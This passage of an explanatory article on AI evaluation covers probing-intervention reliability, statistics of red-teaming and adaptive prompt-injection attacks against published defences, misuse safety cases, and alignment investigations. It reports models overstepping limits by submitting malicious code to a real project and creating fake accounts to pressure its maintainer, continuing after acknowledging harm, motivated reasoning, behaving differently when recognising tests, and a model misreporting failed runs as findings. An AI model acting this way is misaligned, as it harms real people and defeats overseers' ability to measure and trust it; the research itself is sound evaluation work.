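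Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They kept every neuron in those layers within its range from natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

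In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on subject-verb agreement, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Interventions that succeed by the wrong route may be rare in ordinary patching, although this test would miss many that keep neurons within their usual ranges.

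### Edits that do too little or too much

An experiment can also fail to make the intended change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an edit *complete* if it fully transforms the property it targets and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. (This differs from the selectivity of a probe, which concerns memorisation.) They measure the completeness and selectivity of an edit with validation probes, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

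Let δ be the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. An edit that switches a noun from singular to plural should make the validation probe 100% sure of "plural". Its completeness is 1 − δ, where δ is the distance from that goal. An edit that erases a property with k possible values should leave the probe evenly split, and its completeness is

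1 − δ · k/(k − 1).

If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 80% after an edit meant to erase number, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is 1 − δ/m, where δ is now the change in the probe's probabilities for another property and m is the largest change possible. If those probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does nothing can't score well just for being selective.

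Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the edit was supposed to change the grammatical number of "boy" but not of "keys". The table gives results for the final layer at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
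| AlterRep | Switches the value using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches the value using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases the value using linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the value from a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More complete edits also tended to reduce BERT's task accuracy more. If erasing a property with a completeness of 0.33 has no effect on behaviour, the model may still be using what remains of the property.

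The low scores for erasure may be partly due to the validation probes. Canby and colleagues point out that every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probes had never seen activations like the erased ones. AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from switching the property instead of erasing it. The study also covers only one model and one task. Still, checking an edit with a separate probe takes little extra work, and a low score is a good reason not to treat a null result as final.

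### Controls before an intervention overrules an estimate

If the estimate is large but the intervention shows no effect, the most likely causes are redundancy and an incomplete edit. To help detect redundancy, a researcher can patch in both directions, removing a component's contribution from a run that works and restoring it in a run that fails. In an AND network, unlike the OR network above, the score is 1 only if both heads are active.

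| Network | Remove A from a working run | Restore A in a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either head is enough) | 0 | +1 |
| AND (both heads are needed) | −1 | 0 |

Removing a component and restoring it each miss a case that the other finds. Both can fail if the network needs any two of three heads. Removing one head leaves the two it needs, and restoring only one isn't enough, so every single-head patch shows no effect. Only ablating heads together reveals that they matter. This test also needs a control that ablates random groups of the same size, because removing enough of any network will break it.

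If the intervention shows a large effect that the estimate missed, the researcher should compare it with patching the whole state and with patching random directions. Each random patch should be scaled up to move the activation as far as the real one. Without scaling, almost any trained direction would have a larger effect than a random one, because in a space of 768 dimensions, two activations typically differ along a random direction by only about 1/28 of their full difference. Even with scaling, a tested direction that is no better than random would outperform all of 20 random directions about 5% of the time.

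Either kind of result needs repeating across prompts. If an effect's standard deviation across prompt pairs is five times its mean, it takes 100 pairs for the mean to reach twice its standard error. The new prompts should also differ in wording and sentence structure from those used to choose the component or train the direction. But repetition can't replace the other controls. Makelov and colleagues tested their layer 8 direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and it still reduced the logit difference by 46.7%.

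## Fixed safety benchmarks and adaptive red-teaming

Patching can push a network into states that no real input produces. Red-teaming avoids this problem because it changes only the model's input, so a genuinely successful attack shows a failure that can happen in use. Red-team results still often disagree with benchmark scores, mainly because the two measure different quantities.

### Average behaviour and the worst behaviour found

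Suppose a benchmark has K prompts, and the model gives a forbidden response to prompt i with probability pᵢ. Scoring one response per prompt estimates the average,

(1/K) Σ pᵢ.

A red team looks for the worst behaviour it can find within a set limit, such as 100 attempts or a week of work. More attempts can only raise the number of failures it finds, whereas adding prompts of the same kind to a benchmark doesn't tend to raise or lower the benchmark's estimate.

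Researchers use "attack success rate" for both quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that it usually means the share of *goals* that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If the goal is to get help with a phishing website, one study may sample a single response and count the goal as achieved only if that response complies, while another may count it as achieved if any of several hundred responses does. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating what counts as success, what population the goals are sampled from, and what the attackers know and can do.

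### How small success rates grow

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1%, the chance of a success is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300.

Repeated attempts at the same goal are usually not independent, because they share that goal's difficulty. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example. CAISI's testers used prompt injections (planted instructions) to try to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would have been almost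 100%. Some tasks were much harder than others, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts.

Two models with the same benchmark score can respond very differently to repeated attacks. Suppose both fail on an average of 1% of attempts across 100 goals. The first fails 1% of the time on every goal, while the second always fails on one goal and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per goal, attackers will have achieved about 63 goals against the first model but only one against the second.

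Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in two Llama 2 chat models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under various randomness settings. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% as randomness increased. But the share of prompts with at least one success rose, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

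Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. With randomness turned off, repeating a prompt gives the same response, so retrying doesn't help the attacker. Later attempts become more likely to succeed if attackers learn from failures, and less likely if the developer bans accounts or patches weaknesses.

In a public competition, these influences left the overall success rate roughly constant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. At a constant 0.5%, the formula gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 140 attempts. That figure can't apply to every goal,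 since some combinations of model and scenario had no successful attacks.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Using 100 attempts per goal to forecast how many goals would be achieved at least once in 1,000 attempts each requires an estimate of how much success rates differ between goals. Applying the average success rate to every goal makes the forecast too high, while using each goal's own observed rate tends to make it too low. For example, a goal with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts. The second method would then forecast no successes in 1,000 attempts, although the chance of at least one is 99%.

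Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that the goals' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit these to the number of successes on each goal. When N is large, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), which gives the forecast

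S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α,

where S(n) is the share of goals achieved within n attempts. If attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Forecasts from 100 attempts missed the success rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points and at most about 6, compared with an average of 12.04 when they used each request's observed rate. They also found that the attack that works better with one attempt may work worse with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the letters of a request started behind a trained attack model but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

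A developer may also want to know how a model will respond to queries that nobody has tried yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use these probabilities to forecast two kinds of risk over n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

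1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk can be high even when every individual probability is low.

They assume that −log p for the worst query follows a power law in the number of queries. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has p = e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has p = e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. This tenfold increase in queries halves −log p from 8 to 4, so the forecast is e⁻², or 14%, for 10,000 queries and e⁻¹, or 37%, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

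For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, one study used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute, though the model rarely produces that sentence. In a smaller test that sampled full responses and checked them for a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the term with a probability above 50%.

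A tenfold error matters little when the forecast is one in a billion, but a lot when it is one in a hundred. Both forecasting methods also assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the test attempts, and an attacker who invents a new kind of attack violates that assumption.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

In one of the clearest comparisons, CAISI tested an agent powered by an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks were not merely overfitted to particular tasks,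 since they worked on office tasks that weren't used to develop them. They also worked on the travel, messaging and banking tasks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Its automated attacks repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and use the score to improve the next prompt. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

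| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against planted instructions | 96% |
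| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Looks for suspicious actions in a second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, attack success rates were as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, but not against PIGuard or in the standard test of MELON. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attack methods varied.

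These results show what a determined attacker with plenty of computation can do, not how often ordinary attackers would succeed. In some tests, the attack program also received the defence's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. On selected scenarios, human red-teamers succeeded in every case and automated search in 69%. But the human figure pools attempts from a competition with more than 500 entrants, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program.

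*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a smaller gap. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7% across several defences, compared with 41.8% for the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 11.5 points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against some defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded against these up to 50% of the time.

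The sampling probably widened this gap. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because at least one fixed attack had succeeded on them against the undefended model. Suppose a fixed attack beats a defence on 21 of the 420 cases (5%), and 20 of those 21 are among the 40. The same attack would then have a 50% success rate on the smaller set without any adaptation. This example is extreme, but measuring how much of the gap comes from the selection would require running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases. With so few cases, a rate of 50% also has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, and the highest of six noisy rates tends to overstate the true maximum.

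The choice of fixed attacks can also hide a model's weaknesses. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks that broke more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark built from attacks on a less robust model may therefore be too easy for a more robust one. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that worked on the Chinese model Qwen but on none of the closed models. These attacks should have a success rate close to 0% against any closed model from the competition, however vulnerable it is to other attacks, because the organisers selected attacks that had failed against it.

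### When adapting adds little

Sometimes an attacker barely needs to adapt. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models on 215 scenarios involving business software such as email and customer records. An attacking model wrote a new attack for each run and could try up to five times, using feedback from a judge. Overall success rates ranged from 32% to 81%, and 64.8% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

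In a separate comparison on 96 cases, allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed attack. Letting the attacker adapt added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 21, so the result is compatible with either no benefit from adaptation or a large one.

The 64.8% figure is weaker evidence for fixed benchmarks than it seems. It is a share of successes, not of all attempts. Even the first attack was new and written for the particular software and task. Dingeto and Leeney also used Claude Haiku to filter the scenarios beforehand, so they treat the overall success rates as upper limits. The test allowed at most five attempts, so it couldn't measure what an attacker might achieve through a long search.

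The difference from CAISI's result may partly reflect how much room the attacks had to improve. If the first attempt already succeeds, adapting the attack can't add much. When developers have trained a model to resist known attacks, those attacks may rarely succeed even though other weaknesses remain. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is therefore likely to be largest for the systems that look safest on a benchmark.

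### How red-team results mislead

An automated judge usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes change the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates can still be 60% for one system (TPR 90%, FPR 30%) and 46% for the other (TPR 76%, FPR 16%). The judge's accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, so they recommend reporting both error rates for each system and attack method. Statistical methods can then correct the measured rates.

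A judge's false positives matter much more when an attack is repeated. Suppose a system never gives a forbidden response, but the judge wrongly reports one in 1% of cases. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the measured chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, the same as for a system that really gives a forbidden response 1% of the time. An adaptive attacker that optimises the judge's score may also learn to fool the judge instead of the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

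Judges can also be too strict about what counts as a successful attack. Dingeto and Leeney had a second model, GPT-5.4, recheck 178 attempts. It agreed with their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 92% of them. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 flagged harm and Haiku did not. This suggests that Haiku missed some successes, although agreement between two models doesn't establish that either is right.

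Studies also define success differently. CAISI counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the planted task. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also required the agent's final message to hide what had happened, while Dingeto and Leeney included attacks that only partly worked. The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The competition's 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging.

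Some forbidden requests in safety benchmarks aren't harmful, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier benchmark of 160 prompts that were meant to violate AI companies' policies. Some asked ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that complying with only one of ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

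An attack can look better than another because it was given more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. With 392 independent attempts, a success rate of 1% per attempt is enough for a 98% chance of at least one success. They also repeated the 160 original prompts 50 times each against Llama 2 7B, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A new attack should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

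Attack effort is harder to equalise across models in human competitions. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, each participant saw the models under random names, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. But participants chose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Adding inexperienced participants would lower the success rate per attempt without making any model safer. Participants also saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. However, each attack had only one turn, so participants could not weaken an agent's resistance over several messages.

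The most serious mistake is to treat a failure to find problems as proof of safety. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That limit covers only attackers like those in the test. Six adaptive attacks on He and colleagues' own defence had average success rates of 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. With 40 cases per attack, those figures correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs. This is a stronger result than a low score on fixed attacks, but a different attack or a longer search could still succeed much more often.

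### From red-team results to a decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm its remaining weaknesses could cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to connect weaknesses to harm in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The example concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm.

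Their red team measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards, rather than a success rate. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards the harm, and each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to as many as possible. This produces a curve of the number of requests answered against the time spent on evasion. For each ban a red-teamer would have received, the testers add the estimated delay to that person's time, because actually banning the account would interrupt the search.

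The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts at causing harm each year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long the people making these attempts are willing to continue. Safeguards slow them down. If r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and E(r) extra days to get past them, then

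p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

Suppose an attempt needs 200 answers and the attacker can make 10 requests a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. The red team finds that evasion adds 40 days. Ten people try each year. Half of them would continue for 20 days but only 5% for 60, and those who get all the answers succeed 20% of the time. The expected number of successes is then 1 a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. If the developer's limit is 0.2, it can release the assistant. If the red team later finds a method that adds only 10 days, and 30% of people would continue for 30 days, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access. (All these figures are invented, and they ignore harm that people could cause without the assistant.)

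Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps red-teaming after release and corrects problems within a month, before the estimated risk passes the limit. In one of their simulations, a method that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, so fixing the problem within a month was fast enough. That margin depends on their assumption that causing harm takes weeks of work and many requests.

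The test requests must also represent what real attackers would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released system. The model must behave in the test as it would in use, which is uncertain if it can recognise a test. The red-teamers must be more capable on average than individual inexperienced attackers, have similar resources, and have good reasons to succeed.

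This last condition may not be enough, because a released system has many users and one of them can share a successful method with the others. Clymer and colleagues respond by letting the red team search the internet for such methods and buy them on illegal markets. They also acknowledge that their model is simple and its inputs are highly uncertain, so a developer should check whether reasonable changes to those inputs would change the decision. Their approach is hard to apply to harms that an attacker can cause with only a few requests, because there may be no time to respond after the first successful attack.

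## Self-reports and artificial tests compared with realistic trials

Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave. A developer also needs to know whether the model will misbehave without an attacker, when it is working on a task and has an opportunity to do harm. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes this question from capability testing, which only requires finding out what a model can do.

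Researchers have two quick ways to study how a model behaves. They can ask it what it would do or whether an action would be right, which takes one reply, or they can place it in an invented scenario and watch what it does. Giving it the full task under realistic conditions takes more time and compute, because the model often works for hundreds of steps. Asking is a proxy because answering a question and carrying out a task are different behaviours. An invented scenario tests the right kind of behaviour, but under conditions that may differ from real use.

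### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

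During that run, the model had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, tested whether the model attacked because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed or corrected supposed evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Others stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people.

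They then took two measurements from the edited summaries. To measure behaviour, they let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the replies to its commands. To measure stated judgement, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 225 continuations per model, 25 for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16.

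With about four clarifications about the target, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. With so few runs, the true rate under the order could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

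Mythos 5 was the extreme case. Across 2,250 runs, the ten models continued the attack or prepared for it 42% of the time. In the main comparison of seven models, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. But the size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

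### What an answer measures

The edited summaries partly explain the good answers. One clarification stated that the attack "lands on real people", so a model could answer correctly by repeating what it had just read. A correct answer, like a successful probe, shows that the information was available to the model, and the resumed run shows whether the model acted on it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without details of the training. A direct question may also raise an issue the model would otherwise never have considered. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which it attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

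The answers also changed during the attack. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, where the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't explain the shift. Another model, Opus 5, judged that in 18 runs the results of the commands counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, in 6 they counted neither way, and in 1 they supported a link.

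Mythos 5 often justified its answers badly. It treated a file meant for an AI coding assistant, for example, as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, but a simple lack of ability is unlikely to explain such one-sided errors.

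If a model defends an attack on a real person when asked a plain question, the developer has found a problem without running the full task. A good answer has a narrower use, which is to make missing information a less likely explanation for misconduct so that the developer can look for other causes.

### Two kinds of recognition, two opposite biases

Järviniemi and colleagues also report a larger test with 100 invented cybersecurity challenges. An AI model simulated the environment, and each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often the tested model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the second figure comes from 100 separate runs of each model.

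| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
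| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's 0% is weak evidence of restraint, because the model mostly stopped when it met or expected practical obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate may be an underestimate, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text-length limit before the test was due to end.

If a model recognises that a test is artificial, the result can be biased either way. The test may overstate the danger, because a model that concludes nothing around it is real may attack more freely than it would in use. It may also understate the danger if the model concludes that someone is testing its alignment and behaves better than usual.

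Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it described an alignment test in 45% of its answers. Counting only spontaneous mentions may miss runs in which the model could have recognised the test, although the question may have prompted the idea. Newer Anthropic models showed much more recognition and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a point of disagreement between AISI and Anthropic.

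A short calculation shows what recognition would have to do. Let q be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its attack rate in those runs and r₀ its attack rate in the others. The measured rate is

q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₀.

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it goes from recognising 2% of tests to recognising 80%, the measured attack rate falls from 59% to 12%, even though the model still attacks just as often when it doesn't recognise the test. But for recognition alone to bring the rate down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, the model would have to recognise more than 99% of tests. That is a lot to require, so it seems likelier that recognition explains part of the fall than all of it.

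### Changing recognition instead of counting it

Comparing runs with and without mentions of testing also doesn't show how recognizing a test affects attacks. The scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones where the harm is most obvious, and obvious harm could reduce attacks by itself. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers have to change whether the model recognizes the test while keeping the task and the opportunity to attack the same. They can do this by altering cues in the scenario or steering the model's activations.

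The study of unverbalized evaluation awareness described earlier did both, and each change affected how often its model produced a special marker. This is causal evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on such cues. But the marker is harmless, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much recognizing an evaluation would reduce serious misconduct. A steering experiment on misconduct would also need random directions as a control.

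The AISI replay instead changed the evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5's attack rate stayed the same, which counts against the idea that it attacked only because it lacked such evidence. The experiment does not show what would happen if a model stopped suspecting an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may be part of why Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but they base this on reading the model's reasoning, not on changing it.

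Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The models could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real deployment data, and the researchers found no confirmed instances of sabotage. That null result is stronger evidence than one from an obviously artificial test. But two of the models frequently refused to engage with some of the safety work, which gave them less opportunity to sabotage it.

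### When an invented scenario exaggerates

Mythos 5's 60% comes from runs that all began after earlier attempts had failed, with the model's cyber safeguards off. The prompts in the published examples also urged the model not to give up. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would attack people in ordinary use.

The 25 out of 25 result in the replay depends even more on the starting point. Those runs began when the model was about to submit malicious code, and the edited summary still listed the attack among its next steps. They measure how often Mythos 5 abandons an attack already under way, which is useful to know for long tasks but is little evidence of how often it starts one. In the original evaluation, it took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs, even though that figure covers a wider range of actions than delivering malicious code. That evaluation was also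 unusually permissive, since the institute disables some safety filters to test what models can do, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider, mostly automated search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from evaluations and training environments. The first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. Neither this result nor the 60% is an estimate of the danger. Many of the transcripts may have given the model no reason to attack anything, and an automated search can miss cases. An earlier search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

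A contrived scenario can at best estimate how often a model misbehaves on tasks that put it under similar pressure. The rate of misconduct in use is that rate multiplied by the share of tasks that apply such pressure. If one task in 10,000 (an invented figure) resembled the scenario and the model attacked in 60% of those tasks, it would attack in 6 of every 100,000 tasks overall.

A stronger objection is that attacking simulated people is not misconduct if the model has correctly worked out that they are simulated. This applies most strongly to GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning usually described the results of its commands as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that this makes the model's behaviour elsewhere harder to predict, but reply that the attacks still broke the limits of the assigned task and that a model can be wrong about being in a simulation. In the four incidents that Anthropic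 describes, the models had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet.

The mistake can also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. A model that misbehaved every time it reasoned this way, and never otherwise, would misbehave in about one in 130 cases. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. This is a good reason not to dismiss such results, although the rate of misconduct in a contrived scenario is still not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

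Invented scenarios are best for finding failures and the conditions that produce them. In the replay, researchers could vary the evidence in a summary hundreds of times without risk to the maintainer, which no realistic trial would have allowed. Researchers can also use invented scenarios to compare models, if the models are about equally likely to recognise the test.

### A tie on benchmarks, a gap in real work

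Artificial tests of ability can mislead in a similar way. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into a single index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, with people grading the results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

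The percentage is the share of grading criteria that the work satisfied. Writing about an earlier round with older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work scoring 65% would still need revision or be rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. Benchmarks that favour tasks that are simple to grade can easily miss such mistakes. An index can still narrow the choice to a few strong models, but an employer choosing between them needs to grade samples of the intended work. Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, so the 17-point gap may be larger, smaller or reversed elsewhere.

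## Correcting many cheap measurements with a few costly ones

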